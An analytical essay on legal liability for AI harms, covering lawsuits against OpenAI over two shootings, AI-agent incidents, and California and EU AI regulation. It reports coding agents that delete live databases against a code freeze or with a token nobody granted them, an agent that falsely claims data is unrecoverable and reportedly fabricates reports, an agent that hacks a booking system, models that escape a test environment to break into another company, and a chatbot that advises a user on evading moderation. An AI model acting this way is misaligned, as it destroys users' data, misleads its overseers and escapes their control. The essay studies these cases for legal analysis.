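Joshi supports her claim by pointing out that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a product and supplies uniform copies of it to everyone. The name proves little, since banks also call mortgages "products". Uniformity is a better argument. One reason for holding manufacturers responsible for faulty designs is that they can correct a fault once for all their customers, and OpenAI can do this more easily than a car maker. Joshi's description of ChatGPT as having built a personal relationship with Ikner is a little awkward for this argument, but the same software can respond differently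 to different people, and the fault she alleges is in the software.

*Garcia* is only an early ruling by one trial judge, and other judges do not have to follow it. Character.AI settled several families' suits in January 2026, so that litigation may never produce a fuller answer.

### Free speech and the user's own crime

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the publication of much dangerous information. In October Joshi told the court that OpenAI could not use the amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The judge in *Garcia* had rejected, "at least for now", Character Technologies' argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbots, according to AP News' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* (2025).

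OpenAI has a better free-speech argument than Character Technologies had. A newspaper may lawfully explain how the media cover shootings, and a university may publish when its buildings are busy. Readers also lose access to information if a chatbot will not discuss these subjects. Joshi argues that she is suing over conduct, which is a stronger response regarding the lack of human review than regarding ChatGPT's answers.

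She also expects OpenAI to rely on Section 230, a federal law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. She argues that the law does not apply because ChatGPT composes its own replies. This is the more natural reading, since Ikner supplied only the questions.

OpenAI's last defence is the plainest form of the ordinary-tool argument, that the gunman is responsible for the crime and a chatbot's maker is not liable when someone uses facts criminally. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) argues that it is silly to think Ikner needed ChatGPT to carry out the attack, since he could have found the same information with a basic internet search. It adds that if ChatGPT refused to discuss guns or past shootings, it would deprive people who ask for neutral or beneficial reasons of that information, while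 a determined criminal would look elsewhere.

Reason seems right about the strongest version of the plaintiffs' case on causation. Askins alleges that Ikner would have been "unable to carry out" the attack without ChatGPT. But according to Joshi, he got the guns from his stepmother, and the shotgun that ChatGPT had allegedly explained to him did not fire. Joshi's claim that OpenAI's negligence was a substantial factor in the deaths is more defensible, because it could be true even if Ikner had other ways to learn what he wanted.

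The public availability of information matters less when the supplier knows what it is for. A shopkeeper whose customer has announced a stabbing cannot excuse himself by saying that the shop next door also sells knives. The availability of the information shows that ChatGPT added little to Ikner's capability, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT's maker was careful.

A user's crime also doesn't automatically excuse a company that could foresee it. OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse requests that could "meaningfully enable violence", so it evidently foresees that some users will make them. But courts should be careful with this argument. If they treated every safeguard as an admission that the company expected the harm, companies would be legally safest with no safeguards. Better evidence that the harm is foreseeable is that people have planned violence with every earlier means of getting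 information.

### Tumbler Ridge and the banned account

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to Michigan Public (2026). The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that 27 people were injured.

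OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account eight months before the shooting. It flagged the account in June 2025 because she had described scenarios involving gun violence, and its staff debated whether to alert the police but decided not to, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays earlier news reports. She later opened a second account. After the shooting, Altman wrote in a letter to a local newspaper that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" about the banned account.

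Families filed seven suits in California in April, and people who had been at the school filed thirty more in September, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). The province of British Columbia sued in October. The victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter.

The families allege that OpenAI's safety specialists judged the account a credible risk of gun violence and that the company overruled them, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI sued over failure to report threat before deadly B.C. shooting* (2026). Jones and Jones reported for Reuters that the families also allege a motive, which is that going to the police would have revealed how many violent conversations took place on ChatGPT and might have endangered OpenAI's plans to go public. OpenAI has admitted that the account was worrying enough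 to ban and that it did not tell the police, but nobody has yet proved that it overruled its specialists, or why.

OpenAI first asked the California court to leave the cases to the courts of British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). A later motion challenges the claims themselves. OpenAI filed it weeks before a largely unredacted version became public on 7 December, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026).

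In that motion OpenAI denies that it has the special duty to warn that applies to a psychotherapist "whose patient makes a serious threat against a readily identifiable person". The duty goes back to *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist in this position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

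Unlike OpenAI, the psychologist was trained to assess patients and saw them one at a time. A user who describes gun violence without naming a target also leaves no specific person to warn. But the police can look into a threat that names no victim, and the families object that OpenAI told nobody, not that it failed to warn a specific student. OpenAI's staff also took the idea of reporting to the police seriously enough to debate it.

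### What specific knowledge adds

In the Florida suits, the plaintiffs have to argue that OpenAI should have noticed Ikner. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's system flagged the user, and people at the company then discussed her. The objection about 100,000 innocent people doesn't apply there, because the filtering was already complete and a person had to make a decision about one account.

This makes the negligence claim much stronger. A court would have to decide whether a careful company would have told the police in June 2025, given what its staff had read. That depends on how specific the conversations were and how OpenAI had treated similar accounts. If it banned thousands of people a month for violent fantasies and reported only those who named a time and place, its decision may have been reasonable despite the terrible outcome. If its own specialists recommended a report, as the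 families allege, the decision will be much harder to defend.

The same knowledge gives less support to the claim of aiding and abetting. Banning a user is close to the opposite of helping her, and failing to call the police seldom makes someone an accomplice. The families therefore need to show that OpenAI helped her after it knew, which makes the second account important. If OpenAI realised who was using that account and let her continue, it would look more like the wholesaler that kept sending morphine to Dr Tate. If it did not realise, ChatGPT may have kept answering someone OpenAI believed it had banned.

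OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. It also disputes the claim that updates in the autumn of 2025 made violent content easier for her to get. It says that she complained about the new versions after a series of cautious answers and said she would use another company's AI, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

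These figures are good evidence that OpenAI did not want to help her, and they would matter a great deal under an intent-based theory. In a negligence case they can both help and hurt the company's defence, because each of the roughly 1,800 refusals gave it a reason to look at the account. The company can then suspend the account or ask a person to read the conversation. The significance of the number depends on when the refusals happened, since those before the June ban had already led to action.

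The count of refusals also leaves out the requests that ChatGPT answered. Bot Mutiny cites a report by the magazine *Mother Jones* that ChatGPT gave her advice on avoiding OpenAI's moderation. OpenAI says that the plaintiffs quote the chats selectively. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Corley refused to keep the conversations entirely sealed, but let the parties black out specific guidance on making explosives or other weapons. This suggests that the passages in the complaints contain some such guidance, though it does not show whether ChatGPT or the user wrote it.

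### Silence after a ban

A shopkeeper who refuses to sell a knife to a man planning a stabbing has obeyed Forge's means principle, because he has not supplied the means. Most people would still blame him if he did nothing more. Banning a dangerous user has the same weakness, because it ends the provider's own contribution but leaves the user free to go elsewhere or return under another name. The provider also can no longer see what that person does next.

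A duty to report only what a provider knows would reward providers that pay little attention, as the rules for sellers can. OpenAI faces stronger claims over Tumbler Ridge partly because its system flagged the account and its staff discussed it. Joshi proposes a duty that covers what a provider *should* have noticed, which avoids this problem.

That duty has a drawback, because it requires someone to read conversations that users believe are private. Ikner allegedly told ChatGPT about his depression, and people who fear that a similar confession will be reported to the police may stop looking for help. OpenAI says it notifies the police when a conversation suggests an imminent risk of harm to others, so the disagreement is mainly about how certain a provider must be before reporting. A reasonable rule might require human review at a fairly low level of suspicion but a report to the police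 only at a much higher one. Tumbler Ridge would test the threshold for reporting, since the review had already happened.

### Tool or adviser

Jay Edelson, a lawyer for some of the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, rejects the comparison with a search engine. "This is not someone typing into Google 'Where can I buy a gun?'" he said, according to Claims Journal (2026). A search engine finds pages that other people have written. ChatGPT resembles an adviser more than a reference book in that it writes a reply for one person, can take earlier messages into account, and invites another question.

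ChatGPT is unlike a human adviser, however, who can usually tell where months of disturbing questions are leading and can be blamed if he carries on. Joshi's lawyers call ChatGPT Ikner's "co-conspirator", according to News From The States (2026), but a conspiracy requires an agreement, and answering a question is not agreeing to commit murder. Joshi's complaint also says that ChatGPT might help a criminal "either knowingly or unwittingly", and she doesn't need to show that it helped knowingly to prove negligence.

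OpenAI also differs from a firm that employs human advisers, because such a firm can train its staff to recognise a dangerous client and tell a manager. If ChatGPT cannot recognise one reliably, or has no manager to tell, OpenAI has released an adviser without the judgement that normally makes it safe to let one talk to strangers. The company chose how many conversations anyone would see, even though it did not see most of them. That is a reason to hold it responsible for its own carelessness, without claiming that it shared the killer's purpose. The Canadian tribunal took a similar view of Air Canada and its chatbot.

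The primary-purpose test favours OpenAI, because hardly anyone uses ChatGPT to plan a shooting. The user-intent test seems at first to favour it too. If the allegations about factual answers are true, Ikner asked for information and ChatGPT supplied it, as an ordinary tool would.

But the test assumes that the user has already decided what to do. A knife plays no part in its owner's decision to stab someone, except by making it easier. Joshi alleges that months of sympathetic conversation emboldened Ikner to act. If so, ChatGPT helped to form his intention as well as carry it out, and OpenAI could not use that intention to put all the blame on him. The excerpts published so far are much stronger evidence that he got facts from ChatGPT than that it changed his mind.

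## AI agents that act against their user's instructions

A person still had to act on whatever ChatGPT told the accused gunman in Florida. An *AI agent* carries out tasks itself. It runs commands, edits files or uses websites, and it chooses most of the steps. *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2025) calls this partial autonomy. The user sets the goal, but a research agent, for example, may use sources other than those the user specified. The user-intent test therefore has to cover what a system does as well as what it writes, and several agents have failed it in ways that harmed their users.

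### The deleted database at SaaStr

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses. In July 2025 he spent nine days making an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs programs from descriptions in plain English. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission, a restriction known as a *code freeze*. According to SaaStr, he warned it eleven times in capital letters. The agent kept changing code anyway, and then deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

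The agent next told Lemkin that he could not restore the data because it had destroyed every version. But on 19 July he found that Replit's rollback function worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). A user who believed the agent might have given up on data that could still be recovered. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described rollbacks as reversing database changes. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on this, so the false statement may have been a bad guess rather than a cover-up. But Lemkin also complained that the agent had hidden earlier bugs by inventing data and reports, which a lack of access to documentation does not explain.

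Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible". The app had used a single database for testing and live data, which SaaStr admits it had not realised. Replit began separating the two kinds of data, gave the agent access to the documentation, and started work on a mode that lets users discuss changes with the agent without it making any. It also promised Lemkin compensation, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

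None of these repairs enforces a code freeze. On 20 July Lemkin posted that apps like Replit had no way to enforce one, and seconds later the agent broke his latest freeze. His instruction was only text for the agent to interpret, and the software did not block the commands he had forbidden.

"I understand Replit is a tool, with flaws like every tool," Lemkin wrote, before asking how anyone could use it in a live business "if it ignores all orders". The comparison with other tools is awkward because people don't give orders to a drill, so a faulty drill can't ignore them.

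### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. The company's founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine job in a test copy of the system when it found a mismatch in login details. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

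It needed an access token to do that, and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletions. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Abdelwahab for Railway, says that the agent "wasn't told to delete a database" but treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. He also acknowledges faults at Railway. Customers who deleted a volume on its website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion ordered directly by software took effect at once. Railway has since added the same delay to those deletions. Tokens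 with narrower permissions were also available, but Railway had not made it obvious which kind to choose.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test copy. Crane calls this a confession, but it is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate. The Replit agent's statement that it had "panicked" is poor evidence for the same reason. But Crane and Railway agree on the most important facts: the agent used a token nobody had given it for this job and deleted something nobody had asked it to delete.

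### Malfunction, rejected means and refusal

A system can depart from its user's intent by malfunctioning, by pursuing the user's goal through means the user would reject, or by refusing a request because its provider designed it to.

*Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes what looks like a malfunction. In September 2026 a user told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to modify only a test copy of a project. It deleted about 48,000 of the real files in 103 seconds, because a type of Windows link between folders led it to misread where the copy ended. This is like a hammer whose head flies off. The agent was doing its assigned job and got it wrong, so the natural question is whether its maker should have prevented the fault, which negligence and product liability law already address.

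PocketOS is different because the agent deleted a volume without asking. It may also have been mistaken about what the deletion would affect, but it would have acted without asking even if it had been right. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a clearer example from Australia. A man asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and it allegedly did so by hacking the booking system and removing someone else, which he had not asked it to do. A hammer can't do this, because its user chooses the method. Making agents more capable will not necessarily help, since an agent that is better at finding ways to reach a goal may also find more ways that its user would have forbidden.

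It is hard to say why the agent deleted the database at SaaStr. It may have done so to clear up a problem, using means that Lemkin had ruled out, or it may have malfunctioned by losing track of the freeze during a long session. A malfunction calls for a more reliable agent, while the use of forbidden means calls for limits on what the agent can access. Keeping the agent away from the live database is the most valuable of Replit's fixes because it protects the user in both cases.

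A system that refuses by design is working as its provider intended. A few ordinary tools also refuse by design. For example, some drink-drivers have to fit their cars with a device that stops the engine from starting until the driver passes a breath test. But that device applies one fixed rule that the driver knows in advance. An AI system's refusal depends on how it interprets the request, and even its provider cannot say exactly which requests it will refuse.

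### The dilemma over refusal

Suppose a man tells an agent to empty his elderly aunt's bank account. An agent that always obeys will move the money and pass the user-intent test, while one that refuses will fail it, even though most people would want it to refuse. A refusal also shows that the provider can control what the agent does for a user. If a similar request succeeds the following week, the provider will find it harder to argue that it only supplied a tool.

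A company that builds an agent to obey everybody also exercises control over it, because it trained the agent to follow instructions and decided not to make an exception for theft. Refusals make a provider's control easier to see, but they don't create it. Treating refusals as evidence of control therefore need not reward companies for building obedient agents, though it may seem to.

The test also needs rewording, so that it requires only that a tool do nothing its user does not intend. It was useful because, when a tool does only what its user intends, the harm results from the user's decision. An agent that openly refuses still meets that condition. It does less than the nephew wants, but it does nothing he did not choose, and he can look for another tool. The Replit agent fails the test because it made a deletion that Lemkin had forbidden.

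Refusing can also do damage. An agent moving a company's records to a new system might stop after deleting the old copies but before writing the new ones. An agent might also pretend to comply while deliberately doing the work badly, which would deceive the user even if it had a good reason. The provider's design would then have shaped the outcome more than the user's decision did, and the provider should be held responsible for it. When an agent refuses, it should therefore do so openly and, where possible, before it starts the work.

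A refusal can also serve the user. An agent that refused to delete live data without confirmation would have done what Lemkin and Crane wanted.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

If an agent does something that neither its user nor its provider intended, there may be nobody to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this the *responsibility gap* in a 2004 paper about machines that learn. He reasoned that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. If a machine changes its own behaviour through learning, neither its maker nor its operator can foresee, even in principle, what it will do, as Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency*. Since the machine cannot bear responsibility itself, society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some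 of the harm they do.

Today's agents only partly fit this description. They do most of their learning before release, so a provider can test the same model that its customers will use. But the argument depends more on unpredictability than on learning, and an agent's behaviour can vary between runs and with the files it reads.

The gap looks widest in criminal law. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, with some safeguards reduced. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), written by three lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, notes that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion.

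They suggest that a company that disables safeguards and leaves a capable model connected to outside networks might be liable for recklessness. But the provision they cite covers a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization and recklessly causes damage, so prosecutors would still have to prove that the access was intentional. The lawyers also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which a court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program had spread across university, government and military computers. Morris had meant his program to enter other people's computers, though, and had misjudged only the damage. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case over the 2026 attack would succeed, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026).

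### Ordinary negligence

The gap is much narrower when victims want compensation, because negligence does not require anyone to have predicted the exact act. The owner of an aggressive dog can be careless in leaving the gate open even without knowing whom the dog will bite or when. Likewise, Replit only had to foresee that an agent with access to a live database might damage it, not what would set off the deletion.

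If courts regard AI as socially useful, Calo told Axios, they are unlikely to hold its makers liable without proof of carelessness. Victims would have to show that a company was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its system, which is harder while the industry is still working out what reasonable care involves. But they may not need to explain the system's inner workings. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, pointed out that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone.

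Mukherjee and Chang think negligence is poorly suited to the task, because users can say that their instructions were lawful and developers can say that they made a general-purpose tool. They cite an accident in October 2023, when a self-driving car operated by Cruise dragged a trapped pedestrian as it pulled over after a collision. The example gives their argument little support, because engineers had programmed the pull-over routine in advance and it did not properly allow for a person under the car. Engineers can test for that kind of fault, and a court can ask whether they should have done so.

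The PocketOS case supports their objection better. Anthropic made the model, Cursor built the agent, Railway accepted the command, and PocketOS left the token in a file. Each can argue that one of the others should have prevented the deletion. But courts often have to divide responsibility among several companies, and the difficulty of doing so does not mean that no company was responsible.

In 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a legal expert group whose earlier statements English judges have adopted, published a statement on harm caused by AI. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, it concluded that existing English law can resolve most disputes, and that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harms. Each reported accident makes similar harms easier to foresee, which weakens this protection. After the SaaStr and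 PocketOS accidents, a company that sells coding agents can hardly say that it did not expect one to delete live data.

### The agent as its deployer's employee

A stricter approach would treat an AI agent like an employee of the business that deploys it. Employers often have to pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, even when the employee broke instructions and the employer took care. Under the same rule for AI, outsiders harmed by an agent could get compensation from the business even if it had not foreseen the harm.

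AI agents are hard to compare legally with human agents or employees. Mukherjee and Chang explain that an agent in law is someone who agrees to act for another person and under that person's control, and software cannot agree to anything. According to Mishcon de Reya, the UK taskforce concluded that AI has no legal personality and so cannot itself be liable. An employer is normally liable only if the employee has committed a wrong.

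This difficulty can be overcome. Mukherjee and Chang point to Roman law, which did not recognise enslaved people as legal persons but made slaveholders liable for business that the enslaved conducted. A slaveholder who had ordered a transaction was fully liable. Otherwise, when an enslaved person did business with a fund the slaveholder had entrusted to them, the slaveholder's liability was limited to the value of the fund. A modern legislature could similarly limit what a business owes for acts of its AI agents that it did not authorise.

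In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal avoided the problem. Air Canada's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that passengers could claim the bereavement discount after buying a ticket, but the airline refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on its website. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, before interest and fees.

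The Air Canada case was ordinary negligence, except that the tribunal treated the chatbot's words as the airline's own. The chatbot only gave information, but the reasoning extends naturally to agents. If an airline's AI agent cancelled the wrong passenger's ticket, the cancellation would count as the airline's own act.

Treating the agent's acts as the deployer's own works less well when the deployer is the victim. Lemkin and Crane had both deployed the agents, so this rule would leave them with the losses. It would at least let the car-rental firms claim against PocketOS, which could then try to recover the money from Cursor or Railway. The rule is also harsh on private users. The man who wanted a place in a fitness class would have to answer for a hack that he did not request and probably could not have carried out himself. He also cannot test and supervise his software the way an airline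 can.

### Reading fault from a system's design

Mukherjee and Chang propose a third reply, which they call *operational agency*. After an AI system causes harm, a court would examine three of its features as evidence about the people behind it. The way the system pursues goals would serve as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a proxy for the standard of care. The court would not treat the system as a legal person or find it guilty of anything. A diagram of how people, companies and AI systems contributed to the harm would then help the court divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users.

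In the PocketOS incident, a court might ask whether Anthropic or Cursor had trained or instructed the agent to finish tasks rather than stop and ask, and how the agent could have checked which data a deletion would destroy. It would also look at Railway's missing confirmation step and the token's excessive permissions. These questions are more useful than the agent's confession because engineers can check the answers against the design and the records.

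The proposal adds least with its questions about safety, which a good negligence lawyer would ask anyway. Its main contribution, and the part most open to doubt, is to treat the pursuit of goals as evidence of intent. If an agent keeps trying until it finds a token, that shows its makers wanted it to be persistent, but not that they wanted it to delete a customer's database. The quantities of morphine in *Direct Sales* were good evidence of what the wholesaler wanted because they had hardly any innocent explanation. But customers pay for agents that finish the job, which is an obvious innocent explanation for persistence. Persistence would be better evidence of recklessness if the makers had seen the agent take forbidden shortcuts in testing and released it unchanged.

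## California and EU laws: regulating the use or the model

Courts usually look for fault in an agent's design after someone has been harmed. Legislators can impose duties on AI companies before then, but they have to decide what should trigger those duties. A law that regulates *uses* applies when someone gives an AI system a sensitive task, such as choosing employees. A law that regulates *models* applies when a company builds a powerful enough model, whatever its intended use. California has concentrated on models, while the European Union regulates both.

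### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) was the clearest capability-based proposal. Both houses passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. SB 1047 would initially have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, at a cost of more than $100 million. From 2027, a state agency would have set the number of operations.

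SB 1047 addressed "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on the same scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a human would have been a serious crime. Florida's attorney general made a similar comparison when he said what would happen if ChatGPT were a person. But the bill used the comparison only to define a kind of harm, so nobody would have had to prove that a model had a guilty mind.

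Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft and misuse, build a way to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

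Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. One kind of incident was a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this increased the risk of a critical harm. The bill would therefore have required developers to report some failures of the user-intent test even if nobody had yet been hurt.

The attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a later violation. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would have been $10 million, or $30 million for a later violation.

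Under SB 1047, a model's capability would have determined whether its developer had duties, but not whether the developer had breached them. A developer that tested and protected its model with reasonable care would not have violated the bill just because a criminal misused the model.

### The argument that toolmakers cannot control use

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research company Answer.AI, criticised an earlier draft in April 2024. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, he argued that the creator of a model cannot ensure that nobody uses it for harm, any more than the developer of a web browser or a calculator can. He thought that if creators were liable, only "big businesses with well funded legal teams" could make general-purpose tools. He wanted legislators to regulate applications in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure instead.

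Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who has founded several AI companies, also distinguished a technology from its applications. An electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and Ng thought it made more sense to regulate those products than the motor.

The bill that reached Newsom required developers to take reasonable care, not to guarantee harmless use, which Howard is right that no developer can do. It also excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The $100 million condition would have exempted most small companies. A start-up that adapted someone else's covered model would have become a developer only if the adaptation took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

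Howard's objection is much stronger for models that anyone can download. Under SB 1047, developers would have had to consider in their tests what might happen after other people modified the model, including by removing its safeguards. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that removing safeguards often takes very little computing power. For a capable enough model, reasonable care might then have meant not publishing it.

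ASIS's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reports that Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" that wrote into law commitments that large AI companies had already made. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that three of those companies, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support. A company can sincerely promise to test its models and still not want a court to decide whether it tested them well enough.

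A better reply to Howard is that developers have a lot of influence over misuse even though they cannot rule it out. Dario Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how well the developer tests them. Amodei runs Anthropic, which benefits if customers and regulators value safeguards, but his point is correct for any model that a company runs on its own computers. A calculator, by contrast, cannot refuse a sum because of what the answer is for. Ball, who does not support SB 1047's approach, also lists monitoring for illicit requests and resistance to jailbreaks among the tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility.

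Ng's comparison has a different weakness. Turning a motor into a guided bomb takes much more work, and the law can regulate whoever does that work. A chatbot can help a person with an attack directly, without any such manufacturer. Rules on applications work well for hospitals and employers, which regulators can find and which mostly comply, but terrorists will not register what they do with a chatbot as a high-risk application.

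### Newsom's veto and SB 53

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and the computing power used to develop them, even though smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment or made critical decisions, and for applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

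The first objection is a reason to cover more models, while the second is a reason to cover fewer uses. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, did not believe that Newsom really thought the bill was too narrow. Whatever Newsom's motives, the second objection is weaker. The same model might summarise emails for one user and explain to another how to grow a pathogen, so a developer cannot test only the dangerous function. The bill would have required tests of the model itself, not of each ordinary use.

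A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but now counts later rounds of training towards that total. It also kept the focus on catastrophes, the published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10²⁶ operations |
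| Who has the fullest duties | Every developer of a covered model | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harms | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | No general prohibition |
| Shutdown capability and yearly outside audit | Required | Not required |
| Reporting a safety incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
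| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

The most important change from SB 1047 to SB 53 is in the developer's main duty. Under SB 1047, a court could have found a developer's precautions inadequate. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and it breaks the law if it ignores that framework or makes false statements about it. But a developer that publishes a fairly weak framework and follows it may well comply. Publication still helps, because researchers, journalists and customers can compare the frameworks, and a company that departs from its own will find it harder to defend itself in a negligence suit.

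### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

Most of the detailed duties in the EU's AI Act depend on use. A system is *high-risk* mainly if its provider intends it for a listed sensitive task, such as assessing students, judging creditworthiness or selecting job applicants. The system's *intended purpose* is the use its provider has in mind, as shown by the instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documents. The definition therefore relies on outward signs of intent, much like the German court's reading of the law on hacking tools.

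Providers of high-risk systems also have to assess *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, meaning use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour. Foreseeable misuse alone does not make a chatbot high-risk if its provider does not intend it for any task on the list, so this duty does not cover chatbots in general.

Suppose a delivery company in Ireland adapts a general-purpose chatbot to screen job applicants. It instructs the chatbot to score each application out of ten and connects it to the recruitment inbox. The Act's list includes systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates. Systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only do a narrow procedural task, are exempt unless they profile people. Scoring applicants on their work history almost certainly counts as profiling.

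The delivery company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it gave the chatbot a high-risk purpose that its maker had not intended. This is true even though the company trained no model and does not sell the system. Once the high-risk duties take effect, it will have to manage the system's risks, keep technical documentation, test for accuracy and make sure a person can oversee the scores. Foreseeable misuse would include a busy recruiter rejecting everyone who scored below seven without reading their applications.

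The chatbot's maker is not the provider of this particular system. It must normally give the delivery company the information and technical help needed to comply, unless it has clearly said that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. A sentence in its terms can therefore spare it much of this work, but makers of general-purpose models have a separate duty to give documentation to companies that build on them.

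If the maker instead advertised the chatbot for screening applicants, screening would be one of its intended purposes and the maker would be the provider. If a software firm built the screening system and sold it to employers, the firm would be the provider and the employers would be deployers. The roles are less clear when a recruiter pastes a few applications into an ordinary chatbot, because one person's brief use may not change the system's purpose.

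This way of dividing responsibility suits hiring. The delivery company knows what the job involves, decides how much the scores matter, and rejects applicants. The main difficulty is that the company can test for unfair scores but usually cannot retrain the underlying model to correct them, whereas the maker could correct them for every customer at once.

### Models with systemic risk

Rules about intended purpose do little about someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cyberattack, since neither the chatbot's maker nor the attacker is offering a system for that purpose. The AI Act deals with such dangers through separate duties for companies that make general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, which is risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models, affects public health, safety, fundamental rights or society on a large scale,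 and can spread through the many products built on them.

The maker of such a model must evaluate it, which includes trying to make it behave dangerously. It must also reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply even if the maker intended the model only for harmless work.

The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The maker can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, based on evidence such as its capabilities or its number of users.

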